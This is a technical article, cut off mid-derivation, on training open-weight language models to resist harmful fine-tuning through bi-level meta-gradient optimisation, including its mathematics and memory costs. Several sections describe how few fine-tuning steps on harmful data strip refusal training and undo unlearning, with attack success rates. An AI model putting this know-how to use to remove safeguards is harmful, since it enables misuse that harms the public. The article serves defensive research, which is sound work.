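# Bi-level optimisation for tamper-resistant model weights

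## Open weights, harmful fine-tuning and the two-level training problem

Bi-level optimisation for tamper resistance trains an AI model so that people who later obtain a copy find it hard to retrain for harmful ends. It matters mostly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before release, the developer simulates an attack by retraining the model, checks how far the attack got, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would get less far. The developer repeats this many times. The method is called "bi-level" because the attacker's optimisation is nested inside the developer's.

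A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this for copies of published weights that other people run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall it. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any filters that came with it. The developer's remaining option is to build protection into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues think this is limited too, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is a safeguard that takes a lot of fine-tuning and data to remove.

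### How fine-tuning works

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text it ought to produce. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

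where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the response's $t$-th token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and every step moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_k).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update, but the principle is the same.

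Pre-training, the expensive part, runs this procedure over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and runs it again on a much smaller dataset. The arithmetic is the same whether the responses in that dataset are harmful or harmless.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the memory needed by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learning only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory to about a third, and attackers benefit from these savings as much as anyone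 else.

### Why safeguards come off so easily

Developers mostly rely on two kinds of safeguard inside the weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge, so that the model can give little help even if it complies. A few dozen fine-tuning steps can undo either safeguard, even if it seemed effective in the released model.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly harmful fine-tuning weakens refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and tracked its attack success rate, the share of 330 harmful test instructions that drew a harmful response. The rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

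Their explanation is that refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. The aligned model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, but after the opening its predictions were much closer to those of the unaligned base model. When the experimenters forced the base model to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore undo most of the alignment by shifting only a few early tokens.

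Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a compatible conclusion from the geometry of the weights. They argue that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, and that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples is enough to disrupt it. The model's internal representations of what is unsafe survive, which would explain why a handful of safety examples can restore refusals. Harmful data does damage with even fewer examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the refusal-related structure inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decays rapidly after exposure to ten harmful examples.

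Unlearning is often easier to undo than it should be, because the knowledge never left the model. If it had, a few examples could not teach the model a whole science again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the display of the target knowledge without erasing it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. Twenty-five LoRA steps on 100 held-out questions raised it back to 61.0%. Those 100 questions could hardly have contained the answers to the rest of the test, so most of the gain must have been recovered knowledge.

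Even unrelated data can have this effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks that had unlearned particular logical clauses and then fine-tuned them on other clauses. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, whereas random drift would have scattered them.

### The threat model

The defender moves first and only once, by releasing $\theta$. The attacker then has full access to the weights and controls every choice in fine-tuning, including the data, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps, and whether to use LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as a search over a set of adaptation procedures, from which the attacker uses whichever performs best on the harmful task. The size of the set roughly represents the attacker's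 budget. The defender never sees the attacker's dataset, but must know in advance which task to block and have some similar data.

The attacker's compute budget needs an upper limit, because no safeguard in $\theta$ can stop someone from training a different model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit well below the compute needed for pre-training and gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable attack. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that holds for 500 steps covers only a small part of the attacks the threat model permits. The threat model also considers only fine-tuning, and leaves out jailbreak prompts and users who paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

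### The two-level objective

Under these assumptions the defender wants a $\theta$ that works well as released and badly after an attack. In its plainest form the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta_K),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k) \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

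The second line is the inner loop, a simulated attack of $K$ steps on the attacker's loss $L_{\text{att}}$, and $\theta_K$ is the resulting model. The adaptation loss $L_{\text{adapt}}$ measures how badly $\theta_K$ does on the harmful task. The defender tries to raise this loss, hence the minus sign. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the model's loss on ordinary material, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability the defender will trade for resistance. The first line is the outer loop, in which the defender updates $\theta$. The defender usually averages over several kinds of simulated attack.

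Without the retain loss, the problem has a useless solution, because overwriting the weights with noise gives strong tamper resistance, as Tamirisa and colleagues note. The retain loss is evaluated at $\theta$, before any fine-tuning, so it protects the released model's capabilities but does not by itself keep the model easy to fine-tune for legitimate purposes.

The difficulty is that $\theta_K$ depends on $\theta$ through all $K$ steps of the attack. To know which way to move $\theta$, the defender has to work out how a small change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta_K$, and the exact gradient takes a lot of computation.

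A toy model with a single weight shows why defending against fine-tuning is difficult. Let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - c)^2$, which has its minimum at $c$ and curvature $h$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to $c$ by $1 - \alpha h$. If $\alpha h = 0.1$, fifty steps shrink the distance to about half a per cent of its starting value, and doubling the starting distance delays the attacker by only about seven steps. Reducing $h$ slows the attack more, but the attacker can compensate by raising $\alpha$. Real loss surfaces are far less regular, and bi-level methods depend on that irregularity when they search for starting points from which gradient descent stalls or moves in the wrong direction.

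The defender minimises $L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K)$, where the simplest choice of outer loss is the attacker's loss with the sign flipped, $-L_{\text{adapt}}$. One reason to choose a different outer loss is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. A defender who maximises it can push it towards infinity by giving the correct tokens almost no probability, which makes training unstable and may hardly delay recovery. Another reason is that the quantity the defender cares about, such as an attack success rate, has no usable gradient, so the defender needs a smooth substitute. TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, pushes the attacked model towards uncertainty about hazardous text. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead minimises the ordinary loss on safe responses, measured at the attacked weights.

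Ordinary meta-learning also has two levels and differentiates through a short fine-tuning run, but it looks for a $\theta$ close to good solutions for many tasks, so that a few steps are enough to learn any of them. Tamper-resistance training instead looks for a $\theta$ far from good solutions to the harmful task. Distance is harder to certify than closeness, because an attacker needs only one easy route that the simulation missed.

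Ordinary adversarial training, which hardens image classifiers and other models against doctored inputs, solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y).$$

The adversary here adds a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a fine-tuning attacker changes the weights and is limited only by the length of the run.

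### How researchers score resistance

After training, researchers run test attacks on the finished model. A test attack lasts $T$ steps, and $T$ is often much larger than the $K$ of the simulation. The main result is harmful performance after the attack, which means little without something to compare it with. An undefended model shows what the attacker could have had anyway. For the other end of the scale, Henderson and colleagues propose a model with random weights $\theta^r$. With $n$ harmful examples $D_n$ and a performance measure $M$, the advantage an attacker gets from the released model is

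$$\max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big),$$

where each maximum runs over the attacker's procedures $f$. A perfect defence brings this to zero or below, and the attacker might as well start from scratch. Henderson and colleagues define a matching measure for compute: the saving, at a given level of performance, from starting with the released model. Work on large language models usually takes random guessing on a multiple-choice test as the floor instead.

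The standard test of that kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry from Li, Pan and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). One version has 4,157 questions, and Tamirisa and colleagues used one with 3,668. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material or leading up to it, because publishing the dangerous material itself would defeat the test's purpose. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not prove the model could carry a project through.

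Guessing gives 25%, and undefended models beat that by much more in some subjects than in others. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on biosecurity but only 47.8% on chemical security. A post-attack score of 35% therefore leaves the attacker with about a fifth of the undefended model's margin over guessing in biosecurity, and over two fifths in chemical security.

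A model that has stopped working would also score low on WMDP. The usual check is MMLU, a four-choice test of 57 subjects from law to physics, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Random guessing again scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the MMLU subjects closest to the blocked domain, because some loss there is intended.

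Tests of refusal need a different instrument, since the question is what the model writes when someone asks for something harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, supply 313 forbidden prompts and a grading rule:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and an automated grader rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a compliant but nonsensical response. Simpler graders miss the nonsense. On this scale, a search for refusal phrases overrated responses by an average of 0.48 compared with human raters, while the StrongREJECT rubric overrated them by 0.01.

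An attacker gains little by removing a model's refusals if the attack also ruins its capabilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count only attacks that reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU, by at most 10%, and they search across 40 configurations of each attack for the most harmful one. Even with that restriction, attacks raised the StrongREJECT scores of all 21 open-weight models tested, including five with added defences, above 0.74.

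The examples used for harmful fine-tuning often come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 334,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm. Annotators marked 55% of the pairs unsafe. Experimenters fine-tune on the unsafe pairs and also use BeaverTails questions as test prompts, so a defence that succeeds in these experiments gives weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who uses different data.

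## The exact gradient through a training run and what it costs, from 2015

The outer loop improves $\theta$ using the meta-gradient, which describes how a small change to the released weights would change the outer loss at the attacked weights $\theta_K$. The chain rule gives the exact meta-gradient in a few lines of algebra. For a large model, the main difficulty is storage, and much of the work since 2015 has tried to reduce it.

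### Deriving the meta-gradient

Suppose someone nudges the weights by a small amount $\delta_k$ just before step $k$ of the simulated attack. The step is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k)$, and its first term carries the nudge over unchanged. The gradient in the second term also changes, because the loss surface is curved. For a small nudge it changes by $H_k \delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of $L_{\text{att}}$ at $\theta_k$, the matrix of its second derivatives. After the step the nudge has become

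$$\delta_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k)\,\delta_k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Chaining the $K$ steps together gives $\delta_K$ in terms of $\delta_0$, and the outer loss changes by the dot product of $\delta_K$ with the outer gradient at $\theta_K$. Moving the matrices to the other side of the dot product reverses their order, which leaves

$$\frac{d L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K)}{d\theta} = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K).$$

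The matrix next to the gradient multiplies it first, so the calculation runs from the last attack step back to the first. The retain loss depends on $\theta$ directly, so the defender adds its ordinary gradient without working back through the attack steps.

A model with one weight illustrates the formula. Let the attacker's loss be $\theta^4/4$, with gradient $\theta^3$ and second derivative $3\theta^2$, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. Two steps from $\theta_0 = 1$ give 0.9 and then 0.827. The factor for the first step is $1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.7$, and for the second it is $1 - 0.1 \times 3 \times 0.81 = 0.757$. Their product is 0.53, so starting from 1.01 should move the end point by about 0.0053, and running the two steps from there confirms this. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.53 times the outer gradient at the end point. The first-order approximation, a common shortcut, sets both factors to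 1 and so uses the outer gradient unchanged.

### The backward pass

For a model with 8 billion weights, each Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, more than any computer can store. Fortunately the formula never calls for a Hessian on its own, only for a Hessian multiplied by a vector. The backward pass carries along a single vector $u$, with one entry per weight, and updates it once for every attack step:

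$$u_K = \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K), \qquad u_k = u_{k+1} - \alpha H_k u_{k+1} \quad \text{for } k = K-1, \dots, 0.$$

The final vector, $u_0$, is the meta-gradient. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute a Hessian-vector product without forming the Hessian. For a fixed vector $u$,

$$H_k u = \nabla_\theta \big( \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta) \cdot u \big)\Big|_{\theta = \theta_k}.$$

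The software computes the attacker's gradient, takes its dot product with $u$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient, however many weights the model has.

Each product uses the weights and the data batch from its own step of the attack. The attack produces the weights in order from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{K-1}$, but the backward pass needs them in reverse, so the defender must either store all the intermediate weights or recompute them.

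### The memory bill for 8 billion parameters

With plain gradient descent, storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at every step of a simulated 64-step attack takes about 1 TB. Each copy occupies 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. An attacker is more likely to use Adam, which also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, usually as 32-bit numbers. *OmniOpt* (2026) puts these averages at about 56 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. For 8 billion parameters they take 64 GB, so storing them at all 64 steps adds about 4 TB. The total of about 5 TB is eight times the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

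Even 16 GB is usually an underestimate. Training in 16-bit precision usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and a defender who wants to reproduce the attack exactly would have to save that copy.

The naive method needs much more memory, because it also saves the activations, the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that differentiating naively through the training of even a toy classifier of handwritten digits would take terabytes. The usual remedy, which the 5 TB figure above assumes, is to save only the weights and optimiser state at each step and recompute the activations one step at a time during the backward pass.

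Checkpointing applies the same idea to the weights. Suppose the defender saves only the eight checkpoints $\theta_0, \theta_8, \dots, \theta_{56}$. To go backwards through the last segment, the defender reruns the attack from $\theta_{56}$ to recompute $\theta_{57}$ to $\theta_{63}$, uses the eight states in reverse order, then discards them and moves to the previous segment. At most 15 states are in memory at once, which take 240 GB for plain gradient descent and 1.2 TB with Adam. The recomputation adds seven steps in each of the eight segments, so the defender runs 120 attack steps instead of 64. A spacing of eight uses the least memory here, because wider gaps lengthen the segments and narrower ones add checkpoints.

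The states now fit in the server's memory with plain gradient descent, but with Adam they still need almost twice that much. The defender could move them to disk, where 5 TB is cheap, but at 5 GB per second, each outer-loop update would require about 17 minutes to write the full run and another 17 to read it back.

### Reversible learning, forward mode and MAML

The modern history begins with a different problem. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, wanted to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate, by differentiating the final loss with respect to them. To avoid storing the run, they ran it backwards. Their optimiser was gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity $m$ alongside the weights:

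$$m_{k+1} = \gamma m_k - (1-\gamma)\nabla L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha m_{k+1}.$$

Given $\theta_{k+1}$ and $m_{k+1}$, we can subtract $\alpha m_{k+1}$ from $\theta_{k+1}$ to recover $\theta_k$, compute the gradient there, and solve the first equation for $m_k$. Plain gradient descent can't be reversed this way, because recovering $\theta_k$ would require already knowing the gradient at $\theta_k$.

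On a real computer the reversal fails because multiplying by a decay factor such as $\gamma = 0.9$ discards a little of the velocity's precision, and dividing by 0.9 on the way back magnifies the error, about 850-fold over 64 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore saved the discarded information, which averages about 0.15 bits per weight per step at $\gamma = 0.9$. Storing only these bits cuts the memory for the trajectory by a factor of 200. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that would mean storing roughly 10 GB of bits instead of 1 TB of weights. However, the scheme depends on exact integer arithmetic, which large-scale training does not use, and this is partly why Engstrom and colleagues rejected reversible learning.

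Maclaurin and colleagues used the method to set 800 separate learning rates for a 100-step training run, and to learn a ten-image training set from blank images. Their algorithm also returned the gradient with respect to the initial weights, which tamper resistance needs, but they declined to optimise those weights, citing "philosophical vertigo". They pointed out that if the learning rate were zero, optimising the initial weights would be ordinary training on the validation set.

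Another way to avoid storing the run is to differentiate forwards. The sensitivity of the current weights to the starting weights, $Z_k = d\theta_k/d\theta$, obeys

$$Z_0 = I, \qquad Z_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k) Z_k,$$

so it can advance alongside the attack and old weights can go. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared this forward mode with the backward pass, again for hyperparameters. Forward mode needs no more memory as the run gets longer, but its running time grows with the number of quantities to tune. It is the better choice for a learning rate and a momentum coefficient. A defender tuning 8 billion starting weights would need 8 billion sensitivities, each costing about as much as another pass through the attack, which leaves the backward pass as the only practical exact method.

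In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which optimises the starting weights. It is a form of the meta-learning described earlier, and its full, second-order version differentiates through the fine-tuning steps exactly as above.

Whether the second-order terms are worth computing depends on the problem. *GradMem* (2026) used MAML to train a small language model to store facts in eight memory vectors through a few gradient steps. With 16 facts and two steps, the model retrieved 99.6% of the facts correctly. Accuracy fell to 4.2% when the second-order terms were dropped from training. This inner loop changed only eight vectors, so the result does not show how much a defender of 8 billion weights would lose by dropping the same terms.

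### Metagradient descent at larger scale

In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues extended exact differentiation to much longer runs with REPLAY, an algorithm that applies checkpointing recursively. It splits the run into $b$ segments and saves the state at the start of each, then splits the last segment into $b$ smaller ones, and continues until a segment is short enough that every state in it can be stored. It goes backwards through that segment, deletes the stored states and moves to the segment before. The recomputed steps must reproduce the originals, so the order of the data and every other source of randomness must stay fixed. For a run of $K$ steps, REPLAY stores on the order of $b \log_b K$ states and performs the equivalent of $1 + \log_b K$ training runs.

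The table compares the options for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 80 GB per state including Adam's averages.

| Scheme | States held, $K = 64$ | Memory | States held, $K = 4{,}096$ | Memory | Forward runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 64 | 5.1 TB | 4,096 | 328 TB | 1 |
| One level of checkpoints | 15 | 1.2 TB | 127 | 10.2 TB | about 2 |
| REPLAY with $b = 8$ | about 16 | 1.3 TB | about 32 | 2.6 TB | 3 for 64 steps, 5 for 4,096 |

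At 64 steps the recursion gains nothing over simple checkpoints. It becomes worthwhile when the simulated attack runs to thousands of steps.

Engstrom and colleagues report meta-gradients for models of up to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, Gemma-2B, they used meta-gradients to choose instruction-tuning examples, which improved its MMLU score by 1.3 percentage points over training on all the data. The run updated only a LoRA correction, and the optimised example weights were introduced 150 steps before the end, so the backward pass covered only those steps. In another experiment they trained all the weights of an image-and-text model for 3,125 steps and introduced the example weights at step 2,800. A defender optimising the starting weights has to carry the backward pass all the way to the first step.

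LoRA would save a defender memory too. Rank-8 corrections are about 0.4% of the size of the full weights, so all 64 states of a simulated LoRA attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, including Adam's averages, would fit in about 20 GB. The released weights would stay frozen during the attack but affect every step, so the backward pass would have to add up each step's contribution to the meta-gradient. But the defender would then be training against LoRA attacks, while a real attacker can use full fine-tuning.

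*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) is closer to the defender's problem. It meta-learned the starting weights of language models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models keep training on a text as they read it, updating roughly every thousand tokens, which makes about eight updates at the shortest context length and 128 at the longest. The updates change only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers, 88 million of them in the 760-million-parameter model.

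*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), REPLAY's main successor so far, shows how fast the computation needed still rises with model size. Thrush, Park and colleagues trained a text generator to write examples that would change another model in a chosen way, and used exact meta-gradients to score each example. They differentiated through up to 96 Adam steps when the model being changed was GPT-2, but had only enough computing power for one step with Llama 3.2.

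The results also bear on how a defender should simulate an attack. In one test, the goal was to generate examples that would imprint a tiny picture of the number 67 on GPT-2's weights over 96 training steps. A generator trained with all 96 steps in its inner loop produced a perfect picture on the second attempt, while generators trained with one or eight steps did not. The choice of optimiser mattered more. Generators trained with plain stochastic gradient descent in the inner loop failed, even when the model that later learned from their examples used Adam.

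### Why the training run has to be smooth

An exact meta-gradient can still be useless for optimisation. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If the outcome of training varies erratically with the starting conditions, the gradient won't predict the effect of any step large enough to be useful to the defender. Long products of matrices can also explode or vanish, a separate problem with its own literature.

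To find training routines that behave better, Engstrom and colleagues introduced a measure they call metasmoothness. They pick a random direction and train the same model three times, first with the original settings, then with a small change in that direction, and then with twice the change. Let $a_i$ be the movement of the $i$-th final weight between the first and second runs, and $b_i$ its movement between the second and third. The score is

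$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{|a_i + b_i|}{\sum_j |a_j + b_j|}\, \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\operatorname{sign}(b_i).$$

The score lies between $-1$ and 1. A high score means that most of the weights that moved by much kept moving in the same direction, so the slope at the first point was still a fair guide at the second.

For a small image classifier, wider layers, moving the normalisation step ahead of the nonlinear one, and scaling down the network's final output all raised the score and slightly lowered accuracy. Metagradient optimisation also worked better on smoother configurations. On one of them, the researchers altered 2.5% of the training images to reduce test accuracy as much as possible, and it fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it by less than one percentage point.

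A defender can smooth the simulated attack in similar ways, but a real attacker has no reason to smooth anything. In the same experiment, Engstrom and colleagues put the altered images into an ordinary, unsmoothed training run, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the effect carried over to unsmoothed training, but these were small classifiers and nobody was trying to undo the damage.

### Obstacles in practice

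Adam causes trouble beyond the memory it takes. The backward pass has to carry sensitivities for both running averages as well as for the weights, which triples the length of $u$. It also has to differentiate a square root. Leaving out some details, Adam's update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon_{\text{root}}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the running average of gradients and $v$ the running average of their squares. Ordinary training sets $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ to zero and relies on $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. The slope of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, however, which becomes infinite as $v$ approaches zero, and $\varepsilon$ does nothing about that because it sits outside the root. Weights that have received no gradient, such as those for words absent from the training data, can have $v = 0$ exactly. Engstrom and colleagues put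 a small positive constant inside the root, $10^{-17}$ for the image-and-text model and $10^{-7}$ when choosing data for Gemma-2B. The larger constant slightly changes the optimiser, so a defender who copies it simulates an attacker who uses not quite the usual Adam.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is another obstacle. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing the full table of token-to-token scores, but their hand-written derivative code covers only the first derivative. *GradMem* found that neither FlashAttention nor the equivalent built into PyTorch, the most common software for this work, supported the second derivatives it needed, so its developers wrote their own. Other PyTorch users have the same problem. In a forum thread titled *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, one user reports that code that ran in version 1.13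 fails in version 2.1, and another suggests rebuilding attention from basic operations. That works, but it requires storing the full tables again, which takes about 8.6 GB at 2 bytes per entry for one 2,048-token text in a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads.

Low-precision arithmetic saves memory in ordinary training but is risky when computing the exact meta-gradient. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation requires 32-bit formats. One possible reason is rounding in the update $u_k = u_{k+1} - \alpha H_k u_{k+1}$. In the 16-bit format common in language-model training, subtracting less than about 0.2% of a number leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning uses small learning rates, so rounding could erase many of the corrections $\alpha H_k u_{k+1}$. A defender could then do the computation for the exact meta-gradient and get something close to the first-order approximation.

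Better software can reduce some of the memory and computing time required. Standard libraries compute Hessian-vector products by running one backward pass through another, which means storing the intermediate values of both. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) used the Hessian's symmetry to compute the same product with a forward derivative taken through a single backward pass, which requires much less storage. In tests that included MAML, this change and some related savings cut activation memory by about three quarters in most configurations and computing time by up to a quarter, with no approximation.

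On models of up to 16 billion parameters, with two inner steps, Kemaev and colleagues' method reduced activation memory 10-fold on GPUs and 23- to 25-fold on Google's TPU chips. Total memory fell only four- to sixfold, because the stored weights and optimiser states made up most of what remained. With 64 inner steps, they would take up an even larger share. Kemaev and colleagues recommend spreading them over many devices, a standard technique called sharding. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the full 5.1 TB would fill 64 GPUs of 80 GB each, or 15 with checkpoints every eight steps, not counting activations.

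The exact gradient still takes a lot of computing time. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a backward pass through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as a single backward pass. By that estimate, one outer update through 64 attack steps, with checkpoints every eight steps, takes as much computation as 200 to 250 ordinary training steps. The defender needs many such updates, usually against several kinds of attack. TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues applied to an 8-billion-parameter model, avoids most of this computation by approximating the meta-gradient.

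## Vanishing and exploding gradients, and the approximations of 2017 to 2021

Memory is one reason to approximate the meta-gradient. Another is that the exact meta-gradient may be close to zero, enormous, or too erratic to follow, even if the defender has enough memory to compute it. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers working on meta-learning and hyperparameter tuning developed several estimates that need less memory or compute. None was designed for tamper resistance, and most suit it less well than they suit the problems they were designed for.

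### A quadratic with 64 steps

For the single-weight model with attacker's loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - c)^2$, the Hessian is just the number $h$, the same at every step. The long product in the exact formula becomes a power:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K)}{d\theta} = (1 - \alpha h)^K\, L'_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K).$$

With $\alpha h = 0.1$ and $K = 64$, the factor is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.0012, so moving the starting weight by 1 moves the attacked weight by about a thousandth. The meta-gradient is even smaller if the outer loss is the attacker's own loss with the sign flipped. The attacked weight is then almost at the minimum, where the outer gradient has also shrunk to 0.0012 times its starting size, so the meta-gradient is about 1.4 millionths of the gradient at the start. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in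 neural networks, where the inner loop's result depends less on its starting point as the number of steps grows.

If the curvature has the opposite sign, so that $\alpha h = -0.1$, the point $c$ is the top of a hill and each step multiplies the distance from it by 1.1. Over 64 steps the distance grows by a factor of $1.1^{64}$, or about 446, so a start one thousandth further from the top ends up 0.45 further away. A defender would like to find such places, since a tiny change to the released weights has a large effect on the attack. But the gradient predicts the effect only of changes small enough to leave the attacked weights on the same hillside. An outer learning rate that suits the case of positive curvature is also nearly 400,000 times too large for this one.

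A language model has directions of both kinds and a great many nearly flat ones. In a nearly flat direction where $\alpha h$ is 0.001, the factor is still 0.94 after 64 steps. The exact meta-gradient therefore gives almost no weight to sharply curved directions, where the attacker recovers quickly whatever the defender does.

### Chaotic training runs

In a real network the curvature changes from step to step, and the factors are matrices. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens to long products of these matrices. If their largest eigenvalue is usually above 1 in magnitude, the product grows exponentially and two runs that start almost together can end far apart, so the meta-gradient is correct but of little use. In gradient descent, eigenvalues can exceed 1 in magnitude where the curvature is negative or where $\alpha h$ exceeds 2.

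In one experiment, Metz and colleagues differentiated through a learned optimiser, a small neural network that replaces the usual update rule. They used it to train another small network to recognise handwritten digits, always on the same batch of data so that nothing was random, and plotted the average training loss while varying the optimiser's weights along a line. The curve was smooth after a few training steps but had jagged stretches after more, and at some points along the line the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. They chose this line from ten candidates to show the problem clearly, and many other directions gave flat, well-behaved curves.

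In another experiment, which is closer to fine-tuning, Metz and colleagues used an optimiser to settle simulated discs in a box into a low-energy arrangement, then differentiated the final energy with respect to the size of the smaller discs. This had worked in earlier research that started near a stable packing, where small changes led to the same final arrangement. When the discs started in random positions, small changes led to different final arrangements and the gradients became very noisy.

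Fine-tuning normally begins near a good solution and uses a low learning rate, which Metz and colleagues note can keep optimisation stable. A defender who simulates gentle attacks may therefore never encounter chaotic training. But attackers can raise the learning rate, and a defender who finds starting weights from which training goes wrong may be moving the model towards the unstable region. The metasmoothness score of Engstrom and colleagues can help diagnose this. It is computed without a meta-gradient, so a low score indicates erratic training rather than a numerical fault in the backward pass.

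A common remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which caps their size. But when Metz and colleagues differentiated through 400 steps of a simulated walking robot, they could not train it to walk with any combination of learning rate and clipping strength they tried.

### What the first-order approximation discards

For an attack of one step, the exact meta-gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{outer}}(\theta_1)}{d\theta} = \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_1) - \alpha H_0 \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_1).$$

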